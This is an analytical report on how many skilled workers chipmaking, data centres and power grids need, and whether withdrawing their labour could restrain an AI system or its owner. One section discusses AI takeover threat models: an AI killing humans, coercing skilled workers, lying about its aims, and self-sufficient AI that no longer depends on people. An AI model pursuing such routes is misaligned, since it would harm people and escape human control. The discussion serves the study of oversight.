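# How many skilled people AI hardware, data centres and power systems need, and what automated maintenance does to human leverage

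## What keeps AI hardware running, and when its workers have leverage

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised computer chips, which sit in servers inside data centres and use large amounts of electricity. Factories called fabs make the chips, using machines from a small number of equipment makers. People build, run and repair all of this. The *AI production stack* consists of the materials, chip equipment, fabs, data centres and power supply, and the transport between them. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses the term "AI production" in much the same way on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to cover everything from chips and fab equipment to power plants.

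Because the stack needs people, they might be able to restrain an AI system, or whoever owns it, by refusing to work. This power is *human leverage*. It is easy to overrate. A crew of twenty may have a great deal of it even if a workforce of thousands has none, because it depends on how soon the machines would fail without the workers and who could replace them.

### One chip, from wafer to server

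Suppose that a Blackwell, a processor that the American chip designer NVIDIA sells for AI data centres, leaves the factory in 2026. The first workers it depends on are at ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Most layers are printed with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the finest layers of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength. ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 full-time equivalents (one FTE is the work of one full-time job) and 5,100 suppliers. ASML also services and refurbishes machines that chipmakers already own, and in 2025 it upgraded EUV systems inside customers' fabs (chip factories) to its newest specification. Its field service engineers install, calibrate and repair machines at customers'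 fabs.

The wafer comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, whose plant near Phoenix, Arizona, produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. To make each layer of a chip, machines deposit a material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive film, print the pattern, bake and develop the film, etch away the excess material, sometimes bombard the surface with ions, and strip off the remaining film. ASML says the full process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

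The Arizona wafer then travels roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan, because all of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that Blackwell needs is there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Workers and machines in Taiwan cut the wafer into dies and mount two of them on a silicon base with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix and Samsung make that memory in South Korea, and Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan. NVIDIA has named Amkor and SPIL to package and test chips in Arizona, but Amkor's plant there is not expected to start production until early 2028.

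The packaged chip is shipped back across the ocean to Texas for assembly by Foxconn in Houston or Wistron in Fort Worth. NVIDIA's announcement of the Wistron plant's opening, *Built in Fort Worth*, reports over 500 new jobs there and plans for 1,000 by the end of 2026. The plant makes the circuit boards for AI systems that each contain 1.5 million parts, according to the chief executive.

At the data centre, technicians mount the servers, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and replace what breaks. The electricity comes from power plants with their own crews, over a grid that control-room operators keep in balance. In New York State, those operators work for the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), where they forecast demand and watch up to nine screens each, day and night.

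### Building, operating and repairing

The effects of a stoppage could appear the same day at one point on this route and take years to appear at another, depending mostly on the kind of work that stops.

Builders put up fabs, data centres and power plants and make new machines. If they all stopped work, the installed machines would keep running. Growth would stop, but only after a delay. Amkor broke ground on its Arizona campus in October 2025 for a factory it expects to complete in mid-2027, so a walkout on the site would not take any existing chips out of service.

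Without repairers, existing capacity decays at a rate that depends on the part. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip on which most AI runs) last about five to seven years, though the figure is several years old and thinly supported, and other parts of a server may well fail sooner. Lithography machines can last for decades. ASML reckons that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but keeping them running has taken decades of servicing, refurbishment and redesigned components.

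Operators are the people whose absence could stop a system at once. When the coronavirus reached New York in March 2020, NYISO's managers were worried enough about losing operators to have staff live at work. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) recounts that 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers volunteered to sleep in trailers beside the two control centres for eight weeks. The operators were still needed even though demand for power was unusually low that spring. Voltage can spike when demand is low and plenty of generation is still connected, and they had to keep it within safe limits.

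The same person may do more than one of these jobs. A field service engineer, for example, can both install new machines and repair old ones, so withdrawing one crew may halt growth immediately and reduce existing capacity over the following months.

### The removal test

The *removal test* is one way to measure dependence on a group of people: estimate how far output would fall if they stopped working. Cotra used a version of it to define "full automation" of AI research. Under her definition, the research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary, and has since used the same idea to define a series of successive automation thresholds.

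Her farming example shows why the test differs from asking how much the machines contribute. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters, and by 100% without people, because tractors don't farm by themselves. The losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, so each is worth little without the other. A fab could therefore depend entirely on its staff even if machines perform nearly every physical step.

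For questions about leverage the test needs two additions. Cotra removes all the humans in a sector, whereas a strike or a withdrawal removes one group and leaves everybody else free to fill the gap. And the answer changes with time. If Y(t) is what the system would have produced at time t with everyone in place, and Y_G(t) is what it produces at that time after group G has left, then the loss is

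L_G(t) = 1 − Y_G(t) / Y(t).

For builders, L starts at zero and grows as plants they would have completed remain unfinished. For repairers, it rises as machines break. For operators, it could approach 1 almost immediately unless someone else takes over.

### Headcount and its near relations

Four things are easily confused: how many people an organisation employs, how many of them it cannot do without, how many others could do their job, and whether the workers can act together.

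ASML's figure of 44,000 counts everyone it employs, including office staff and managers as well as the engineers who keep EUV machines running. The company evidently thinks it could manage with fewer people, since in January 2026 it announced a reorganisation that could remove a net 1,700 positions, mainly leadership roles in its technology and IT departments.

The number of indispensable workers grows with the time they have to cover, as NYISO's experience in 2020 shows. Only seven of its sequestered staff were on duty at any one time, working 12-hour shifts, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. Seven people were therefore enough for a shift and 14 for a full day, but NYISO wanted 31 operators on site to last for weeks. The caterers were also indispensable, although their skills are common, because the operators could not leave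 to buy food.

It is harder to say how many outsiders could do the job. Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* reported that an operator needed months of training on NYISO's software, and that many recruits had run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control. Operators therefore seem hard to replace with new recruits, but the article also describes a fallback. If NYISO lost both control centres, two utilities, Con Edison and National Grid, would take over the southern and northern halves of the state, and they rehearse this every year. Handing the work to people who already know much of it might take far less time than training new operators. The pool of substitutes also determines the critical refusal share, the fraction of qualified people who must refuse before too few remain.

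Being technically indispensable does not make workers able to act together. Dockworkers are the standard example of a small group that can disrupt a whole economy. Fox-Hodess (2023), in *No Magic Bullet*, reports that she began her research on dockers' unions expecting their position to explain their strength, but concluded the opposite. Colombian dockers had a powerful national union until the country privatised its ports in the early 1990s, which destroyed the union overnight. Three decades later, they were still struggling for basic recognition, though they worked in the same ports and at the same choke point. Workers along the Blackwell's route face an added difficulty because they have different employers and work under different governments. But they might not all need to act if stopping one stage can stop the rest.

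### When a stoppage bites

Even indispensable workers have no leverage if the owner can wait them out. Their leverage depends on three durations. *Time to failure*, F, is how long the system keeps working after its maintainers leave. *Replacement time*, R, is how long the owner needs to put other workers or machines in their place. The third, H, is how long the workers can hold out before they need their wages, lose their nerve or give way to a court order. A stoppage hurts the owner only if F is shorter than both R and H, and the harm then lasts for roughly the smaller of R and H, minus F.

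Two invented crews show how little the headcount has to do with it.

| | Server assemblers | Machine repairers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the crew | 2,000 | 20 |
| Time to failure (F) | 6 weeks, from stock | 3 weeks |
| Replacement time (R) | 2 weeks | 78 weeks |
| Time they can hold out (H) | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Weeks of lost output | 0 | 7 |

Automation can reduce workers' leverage without taking over anyone's job. Suppose a factory's 2,000 assemblers go on strike. The company trains substitutes in two weeks and supplies customers from its full warehouse in the meantime. If the factory's 20 repairers strike instead, production stops from the third week until the strike collapses in the tenth. Now suppose the owner buys better diagnostic software and a stock of spare parts, so that the machines can run unattended for 12 weeks. The repairers are as hard to replace as before, but their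 strike would collapse two weeks before it affected production.

In real systems, output usually falls gradually before it stops, replacements arrive a few at a time and make mistakes, and a fab may need a while to recover after its staff return. If an employer or a government withdraws the workers permanently, H no longer applies and only F and R matter.

### Why some people are hard to replace

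One reason for a long replacement time is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and that nobody has fully written down. AI Impacts calls much of the knowledge in chip production "local and illegible", passed on through apprenticeship and experience, and says other organisations have found it hard to copy.

ASML has had this problem with its own products. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 lithography machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work, but the engineers who know them are retiring and taking their domain knowledge with them. About ten years ago ASML started a programme to keep the machines running until at least 2035. Its staff recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer old parts and redesign the critical electronics. This supports the argument from tacit knowledge, since even the manufacturer could lose track of how its own machine worked. But it also shows that people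 can reconstruct such knowledge, given years and a reason to pay for it, so tacit knowledge seems to lengthen R rather than form a permanent barrier.

Besides skill, workers can draw strength from *positional power*, the power to disrupt a large system from their place in it, whatever their number. *Labor Power and Strategy*, a book review in New Politics, quotes the labour economist John Dunlop, who wrote in 1949 that a strategic position "is not identical with skill". The historian John Womack, whose ideas the reviewed book debates, gives the example of janitors, without whom a big office building soon becomes unusable.

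Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) sorts these sources of strength into types that fit the time condition quite well. Scarce skills and low unemployment give workers *marketplace bargaining power*, which amounts to a long R. If they can also live for a while without wages, H is longer too. *Workplace bargaining power*, her nearest equivalent to positional power, comes from tightly linked production, where a local stoppage spreads. Factories that rely on just-in-time deliveries are more exposed to it because their small stocks make F short. *Associational power* comes from unions and parties, and it determines whether workers can use the other two.

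Positional power is hard to measure. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to do so in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), published after his death, using national tables of what each industry buys from the others. According to a review in New Politics, he found that workers in more disruptive positions earned somewhat more but were hardly more inclined to strike. The reviewer guesses that the threat of a strike was enough. If so, workers in an industry with few strikes may still be powerful, and strike records alone will understate their leverage.

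Fox-Hodess argues that the state is more likely to intervene in more strategic industries, and Womack concedes that if workers lack public sympathy, a government could find civilian or military replacements within a week. A government may be able to shorten R in ways that a private employer cannot.

### Whom the workers would be checking

Workers could use their leverage against an AI system that is acting against people's wishes, or against the company or government that commands an AI system. Their position is very different in each case.

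AI Impacts makes the most extreme version of the argument about the AI system. An AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, because it would kill the people who run the grid and make its chips. The essay considers several replies. The AI might learn the necessary skills first, but it would have to test them, and people would notice an AI running its own chip plant more easily than one lying about its aims. It might persuade or coerce skilled workers to keep working, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. Or it might have no long-term goals and not care about its survival, in which case the prospect of its own destruction wouldn't deter it, but there would also be much less reason to expect an attack. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that it overstates the difficulties by overlooking partial solutions that an AI searching for a way around them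 would find.

That argument holds even if nobody strikes, because it concerns what the AI would lose if people were gone. It applies much less to an AI that leaves people alive and keeps paying them. In that case, workers have leverage only if they notice that something is wrong, agree on it and refuse to work. The deterrent would also disappear with what Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she describes it as AI joined to factories, mines and robots that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died of a plague.

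If an AI system went rogue, its owners and the authorities would presumably want the machines off too. A grid operator who cut power to the data centre would be following instructions, and the time needed to replace that operator would hardly matter because no employer would be looking for a replacement. If the danger came from the company or the government itself, an operator who cut the power would be breaching a contract or committing a crime, and those looking for a replacement would have money, courts and perhaps soldiers.

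## Workforce counts in chipmaking and chip equipment

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025 and 91,353 two months later. Its annual report divides them by job:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerks | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
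| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

TSMC's technician count barely rose in a year when its revenue grew by 32%. Higher prices probably explain part of the revenue growth, and automation may have saved some labour, but the company didn't need to add technicians in proportion to its sales growth. Most of the new staff were professionals, a category that presumably includes its engineers.

TSMC hired over 9,200 people in 2025 but grew by about 6,700, so roughly 2,500 must have left, or 3% of the workforce. The company evidently copes when these departures are spread across the year and across departments, but losing 2,500 people from one department in a week would be much harder to manage.

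ASML's 44,000 people include more than 16,000 in research and development and around 10,000 in customer support. If the researchers stopped work, fabs would keep using their existing machines, and the harm would come years later, when new models failed to appear. Losing the support staff, who include the field service engineers, would cause harm much sooner. Thousands of ASML's machines are in use, so there can be no more than a handful of support employees per machine, and only some of them will know EUV. ASML's planned job cuts largely spare this group. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that customer support, manufacturing and sales will keep growing.

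The other large firms are similar in size. In 2024 Samsung's chip division had more than 70,000 employees in South Korea, and the memory maker SK hynix had about 32,000. Applied Materials, an American company whose products include deposition equipment, had about 36,000. Lam Research (best known for etching), Tokyo Electron (coating and developing) and KLA (inspection) had between 15,000 and 20,000 each. These figures are rounded and two years old. With TSMC and ASML included, the total for the eight companies is a little over 300,000 people.

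### One fab: TSMC Arizona

TSMC's site near Phoenix shows how much more labour it takes to build a fab than to run one. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that 12,000 people were working on the site in August 2023, before the first fab had produced anything, though some of them may have been building the second fab. By May 2025 the first fab was in production with a staff of about 3,000, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025).

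TSMC's Arizona project was delayed by a year despite its large number of builders. Wccftech's *TSMC Continues To Fight Criticism For Bringing Foreign Workers* reports that executives blamed the delay mainly on the difficulty of installing the machines. TSMC wanted experienced people from Taiwan to help, but accounts differ on how many. 9to5Mac mentions around 500 workers to speed up construction, while Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* reports that the company said it needed more than 1,000.

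Union representatives rejected the claim that local skills were lacking. They argued that Arizonans had been building fabs and installing equipment for Intel for 40 years, and that the unions had supplied all the hours TSMC asked for. TSMC wanted to bring in its own people and the unions wanted the jobs, so both sides had something to gain from their claims. Still, the fab was late even with 12,000 people on site, which suggests that a shortage of a few hundred experienced installers can delay a project employing thousands. Local workers might have been able to learn the job if TSMC had started training them earlier.

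The permanent staff are mostly engineers, who need a degree, and technicians, who don't, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). If Arizona had the same mix as the whole company, its 3,000 employees would include about 1,500 professionals and 800 technicians. Arizona's actual share of technicians is probably higher, because TSMC's head office and most of its research are in Taiwan. Fabs run around the clock, commonly with four rotating crews. On that schedule, about 200 of the 800 technicians would be on duty at a time, divided among several trades that can't easily do each other's work.

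World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈*, a Chinese-language article on TSMC's training schemes in Arizona, describes those trades and the ways into them:

| Role | Work | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing specialist | Entry-level production work | 11-week course |
| Process technician | Operates and monitors chemical and gas systems | Short course before hiring, or an apprenticeship of 18 to 24 months |
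| Equipment technician | Maintains the chipmaking machines and finds faults | Courses of 5 to 18 weeks before hiring, or an apprenticeship of 18 to 24 months |
| Facilities technician | Maintains pipes, electrical systems and chemical supply lines | Apprenticeship, 12 to 18 months when it began in 2024 |

Process engineers decide how each manufacturing step should run and work out what has gone wrong when too many chips fail. Field service engineers work alongside them but are employees of the equipment makers, not the chipmaker. ASML, for instance, employs second-line EUV support engineers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and formally opened a training academy in Phoenix in 2025.

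Wccftech cites an estimate that TSMC's Arizona site would need 10,000 well-paid workers at peak operation, only 4,500 of them full-time TSMC employees. The estimate is old and defines "worker" loosely, so the other 5,500 may include people who rarely enter the fab. But if it is even roughly right, a count of TSMC's staff leaves out about half the people whose work the site uses.

Forecasts of direct employment have grown with the site. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at the first three fabs. The first already employs about 3,000, so the other two would need only about 1,500 each, perhaps because they can share managers, trainers and support departments. Taiwan News gives 12,000 for the first three fabs plus the expansion that TSMC announced in March 2025. After a further commitment in July 2026, EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer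 Output* (2026) reported a projection of more than 21,000 positions after construction. That figure may well include jobs at other firms.

Most of those jobs are years away. Machines were due to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

### How long it takes to train a replacement

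Training times give real figures for replacement time, R. *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*, from Greater Phoenix's economic development council (GPEC), describes how TSMC sent early Arizona recruits to Tainan, Taiwan, for 12 to 18 months to work beside mentors in a working fab. Engineers need that training on top of a degree. Technician apprenticeships take 12 to 24 months, so the 78 weeks in the earlier machine repairer example is about right for someone with no prior training.

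Graduates of the new short courses receive a certificate and an interview with TSMC, but would still have to learn the machines in its fab. Apprentices are on TSMC's payroll from the start and spend much of their time on the job, so the two routes end at different levels of skill. Eleven weeks may be a fair guess at R for the simplest production jobs, but an owner facing a walkout would be unwise to use it for the people who repair machines.

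UDN's *台積電攜手亞利桑那州立大學培訓設備技術員 三批學員已上線* reports that three cohorts of equipment technicians have finished training at Arizona State University and started work on the production line. The university plans new cohorts every year. TSMC took two and a half years to set up the training system, which covers five schools and four kinds of technician. A company that already has such a system can replace people faster than one that must first build it.

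Nobody seems to have measured how long workers take to become fully productive, as opposed to finishing a course. Length of service gives a hint, but the evidence is mixed. TSMC's employees have been there for 8.9 years on average, and a newcomer with 18 months of training would presumably be slower to recognise an unusual fault. But 52% of ASML's employees joined less than five years ago. The company has grown quickly and still keeps its machines running, so it can't need everyone to have decades of experience. It may depend on a much smaller number of veterans whom the others ask for help.

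ASML and TSMC both spend heavily to pass on skills. ASML told reporters at its annual results that an average of 400 employees a day practise at one of its training centres on the machines that customers have in their fabs. TSMC gave its staff an average of 90 hours of training in 2025, and its employees added 656,387 entries to an internal trade-secret register between 2013 and 2025.

Those entries weaken workers' leverage a little, because the company keeps an engineer's written procedures after the engineer leaves, and a successor can read them. But reading about a repair is a poor substitute for having done it, which is presumably why TSMC flew its first recruits across the Pacific to learn in person from people with that experience.

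### Where the skill is concentrated

ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. If its engineers stopped coming, a chipmaker couldn't turn to a rival firm that knows the machines equally well. The chipmaker would have to rely on its own staff or on former ASML employees.

About 3,000 of TSMC's employees, roughly 3% of its workforce, are in Arizona, and most of the rest are in Taiwan. *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that the company planned to recruit 8,000 people for its Taiwanese plants that year, more than it expects to employ at its first three Arizona fabs combined.

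This gives the two workforces very unequal leverage. If technicians in Phoenix refused to work, TSMC could draw on more than 80,000 colleagues abroad, many of whom already run similar machines. Shortly before production began in late 2024, TSMC had already brought in about half of its 2,200 Arizona employees from Taiwan, and they made up only about 1% of its total workforce. If engineers in Taiwan refused to work, or a war or blockade cut them off, the Arizona workforce could not replace them.

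Visas limit how fast TSMC can move people between countries. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) quotes Yeh Chun-hsien, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council, as saying that TSMC has had trouble getting visas for staff from abroad. So R for an Arizona strike could be anywhere from a few weeks to many months, depending on the American government, which could speed up visas if it wanted the chips badly enough. Yeh also said that TSMC hopes its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment will follow it to the United States. Until they do, some of the skilled people needed to make wafers in Arizona will be in Taiwan, even if every employee in the fab is American.

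ASML's workforce is more spread out, with more than 60 locations on three continents. But 28% of its employees are not nationals of the country where they work, so even without a strike, the company could lose some of them if immigration rules changed.

### Why a shortage is weak evidence of leverage

Chip companies often say workers are scarce. The best-known projection of the shortage is *Chipping Away*, published in 2023 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chipmakers, and the consultancy Oxford Economics. *Chipping Away* projected that the American industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them could go unfilled. It compared the forecast number of jobs with the number of qualified graduates there would be if students kept completing degrees at the same rate. The association's members had an interest in public money for training,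 though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

This kind of projection has little to do with the removal test, because it concerns the extra workers companies would like to hire at roughly current pay, not the loss of existing workers.

Suppose one fab has 220 equipment technician positions and 200 technicians, while another has 200 positions, all filled, and gets 400 applications a year from people with no fab experience. Only the first has a shortage, which it can probably manage with overtime and some delayed maintenance. If all 200 technicians walked out at each fab, operations would deteriorate in much the same way at both, and the second fab's applicants would be of little use for a year or more. A shortage affects leverage mainly when it leaves no trained people free to step in. Even then, it affects R, not how badly the fab needs the work done.

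The Arizona shortage seems to be one of training places rather than people. The community colleges around Phoenix have trained 900 people in a short semiconductor course since 2022, and World Journal reports a waiting list of 4,000 applicants who have passed the entry assessment. The same article says that the state's existing chip workers, at companies such as Intel and Microchip, mostly have experience of older kinds of manufacturing. Rose Castanares, the president of TSMC Arizona, told Axios that the state had plenty of workers who could be useful to the company after training.

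Projections based on current graduation rates don't account for the workers that higher pay would attract. Technicians in Arizona earn about $30 an hour, more than the state average. In Taiwan, TSMC planned to offer new engineers with a master's degree an average of NT$2.2 million a year, or about $69,000. Its revenue in 2025 was about NT$42 million per employee, some 19 times as much. Much of that revenue pays for machines and buildings, but TSMC could still raise its offer substantially before labour costs threatened the business. Higher pay would attract some experienced EUV technicians from other firms, bring others out of retirement and persuade more students to train, though the new technicians would need time to gain experience.

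If TSMC's Taiwanese engineers leave Arizona, the effect on output will be better evidence than any projection of how much chipmaking depends on experienced staff. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them went on three-year assignments that are now nearing their end. Most of the Taiwanese staff were there to train new employees. If output holds up after they go home, the new employees can manage without them, though only after years of training. If output falls, the trainees didn't learn some of what the engineers know.

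TSMC may extend some of the postings, which would make the result harder to interpret because it might do so only out of caution. The fab made a profit of NT$16 billion in 2025, its first full year of mass production, but the Taiwanese staff were still there, so the profit doesn't show whether the fab can run without them. It does show that a mixed workforce, including many people new to the industry, could run an advanced fab within months of starting production.

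A workforce that mixes American and Taiwanese staff may find it hard to act together. Thirteen former employees sued TSMC in 2024, alleging an "anti-American culture" in which Taiwanese and other Asian staff got better opportunities. Temporary staff with jobs to return to in Taiwan have less reason to join a dispute in Phoenix, and the company could send them home if they joined one.

### What the totals leave out

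Most of the people in these totals don't work only on AI chips, and many don't work on them at all. High-performance computing brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, up from 51% the year before, and smartphones brought in 29%, according to Manufacturing Dive. If TSMC's workforce were split in the same proportions as its revenue, about 52,000 employees would work on high-performance computing. The number working on AI must be lower, since high-performance computing also includes ordinary computer processors, and expensive AI chips probably need fewer workers per dollar of sales.

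In practice, TSMC's staff can't be divided neatly between AI chips and other chips. The company made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and a technician who repairs an etching machine may keep both phone chips and AI processors in production on the same afternoon. This has two opposite effects on leverage. Technicians often couldn't stop only the AI chips, because their refusal to work would also hit phone and car makers, which would put more pressure on TSMC to settle and on the government to break the strike. But if the staff on AI chips walked out, TSMC could move people over from phone chips, so the pool of substitutes is much larger than the number of workers on AI chips.

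The totals also leave out most of the people who work for suppliers. TSMC's count of 90,557 employees excludes the more than 1,800 outside security workers it used in 2025 and the equipment makers' engineers in its fabs. The gap is wider at ASML, which buys in about 80% of the value of its materials and parts. About 900 of its 5,100 suppliers provide things that go into its products. One of them, the German optics company Carl Zeiss SMT, helps to develop the projection optics for EUV machines.

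Many of those 900 firms probably make parts that ASML could buy elsewhere within weeks, but a few may employ a small team whose work nobody else can do. Identifying the workers who could stop EUV production would mean checking, for each part, how much stock ASML holds and how long another company would need to make it.

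## Workforce counts in data centres

A running data centre needs far fewer people than a fab. TSMC's first Arizona fab has about 3,000 staff, whereas a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 50, half of them contractors. Industry representatives gave the data centre figures for *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. They said that building one takes 12 to 18 months and about 1,500 workers at the peak, or 30 for every person who works there once it is running.

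Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, with 13% of reported global capacity. JLARC estimated that more than 8,000 people, including contractors, worked full time in Virginia's data centres in the 2023 financial year. The sites used about 5,050 megawatts (MW), so there were about 1.6 full-time workers per MW.

The companies' rule of thumb, 50 workers per 250,000 square feet, seems to overestimate staffing. Virginia had 63 million square feet of data centre space, which would need 12,600 people at that rate. Buildings on one campus may share staff, and the newest ones may not yet have filled up.

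Operators that claim Virginia's sales-tax exemption, about 90% of the industry, must report their jobs to the state. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives totals of 7,955 jobs for the 2024 financial year and 9,395 for 2025. Jobs grew by 18% while annual investment grew by 52%, to $48.6 billion. Nobody checked the figures, but the exemption requires a minimum number of new jobs, so the companies had little reason to underreport.

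PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) puts direct employment in Virginia's data centre industry at 49,000 in 2024, six times the number the operators reported. PwC presumably includes many people who don't work in the buildings, so its figure is not very useful for the removal test.

### Abilene and other large AI sites

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building and Oracle runs, is one of the largest AI sites in the world. Published figures for its permanent staff range from 57 to 1,000. Advisor Perspectives (2025) explains that the lowest figure is only the minimum that the developers guaranteed at one site in return for a tax break. Crusoe expected more than 100 technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. A guest on Texas Standard, a radio programme, put the number at about 300. Oracle expects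 1,000 long-term jobs and says the project created 9,000 construction jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

A company that wants a tax break has reason to announce more jobs than it guarantees. Floor space gives a rough check on the job figures. Abilene will have about 4 million square feet, which would need 800 people by the industry's rule of thumb and about 500 at the ratio JLARC found across Virginia. Oracle's figure may be somewhat high, and 300 looks low.

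Shackelford, a second Stargate site 20 km away, should have more than 1,600 permanent jobs, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects its capacity at 1,400 MW, and TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gives 1,200 MW for Abilene. The figures for the other sites in this table come from Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026), and the Virginia row uses JLARC's estimates.

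| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Capacity (MW) | Permanent jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Virginia | 28,000 | 8,000 | 5,050 | 1.6 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Stargate, Shackelford | 5,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | 6,000 | "hundreds" | 2,000 | under 0.5 |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | 4,000 | 300 | not given | – |
| Amazon, north-west Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 | not given | – |

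Only the Virginia row describes data centres that were already running. The others are companies' forecasts, and the Shackelford forecast may include people who will run the site's gas-fired power plant.

AI sites have fewer people per megawatt mainly because their equipment draws more power in the same space. Abilene is expected to use about 300 watts per square foot, compared with 80 in Virginia. Under Oracle's forecasts, both Stargate sites would have more staff per square foot than Virginia has, so a low number of staff per megawatt doesn't mean that maintenance has been automated.

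OpenAI's own headline estimate is much larger, at over 100,000 jobs from 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, or 22 per MW. But that total includes temporary builders and workers at suppliers and local businesses, as well as permanent staff.

According to Gizmodo, Microsoft's filings in Texas show that it employed 325 people across all its data centres in the state and expected to need about 11.8 million hours of work to build new ones. Advisor Perspectives reports that Microsoft expected to have 791 employees and contractors at its Texas sites by the end of 2026. At 2,000 hours a year each, those 791 people would take more than seven years to work the number of hours expected for construction.

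Permanent staff cost very little compared with the machines they look after. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Shackelford at $53 billion, or about $33 million per permanent job. Data centre workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average. If Oracle paid the same in Shackelford, doubling everyone's wages would cost an extra $160 million a year, or 0.3% of the capital cost. Oracle could easily afford either to settle a pay dispute or to fly in expensive substitutes.

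### Who can restore service after a fault

*AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists the permanent roles at Oracle's sites as technicians, facilities engineers, security teams and logistics staff. JLARC also lists network engineers, and mentions electricians and pipefitters among the contractors.

| Role | What they do after a fault | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Replace failed parts and reconnect servers | On site |
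| Electrical and cooling staff | Isolate broken equipment, switch to backups and make repairs | On site or on call |
| Network staff | Reroute traffic; replace faulty switches and cables | Remotely for the first task, on site for the second |
| Controls and monitoring staff | Notice alarms and operate equipment through software | Either |
| Logistics staff | Find and order spare parts | Mostly on site |
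| Security guards | Let repairers in, and at some sites watch the alarms | On site |

Server technicians appear to be the largest group. When Oracle began hiring for Abilene, it advertised for at least 35 technicians, three site leads and one physical security manager, according to Data Center Dynamics. But electrical and cooling staff probably have more positional power, because a power or cooling failure can shut down a whole hall, while a server technician usually deals with a fault in one machine.

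The difference is clearest in colocation data centres, where the owner rents space to other companies, often 20 or more. Each tenant's staff look after that tenant's servers, and the owner provides power, cooling and security. A strike by one tenant's technicians would hardly affect the other tenants, but a strike by the owner's electricians would put all of them at risk. Workers in the same building may have many employers, which makes it harder for them to act together.

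Replacement times also differ by role. Saint Martin's University and Oracle run a 12-week course for data centre technicians, while electricians normally serve a four-year apprenticeship. *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the state is contributing over $3 million towards 95 hires at an Oracle site, or more than $31,000 each. This suggests that even hires who need only a short course are expensive to prepare. For work that staff can do remotely, the owner could look for substitutes anywhere in the world.

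### How many people it takes to fill one post

A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. If they lose 12% of their hours to leave and sickness, it takes

168 / (40 × 0.88) ≈ 4.8 people.

*Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015) uses the same method, adding the hours needed for maintenance before dividing by the hours each person can work. Van Loo wrote it for the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres and certifies how well they are run. For the most critical sites, he recommends keeping at least one or two qualified operators in the building at all times, which takes 5 to 10 people.

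Suppose a data centre has two facility operators, two server technicians, one network technician and two guards on every shift. Filling these seven posts around the clock takes about 33 people. A staff of 50, which JLARC gives as typical, would leave 17 for management and daytime maintenance. At night, only seven people would be in the building, and only the two facility operators could deal with a power failure.

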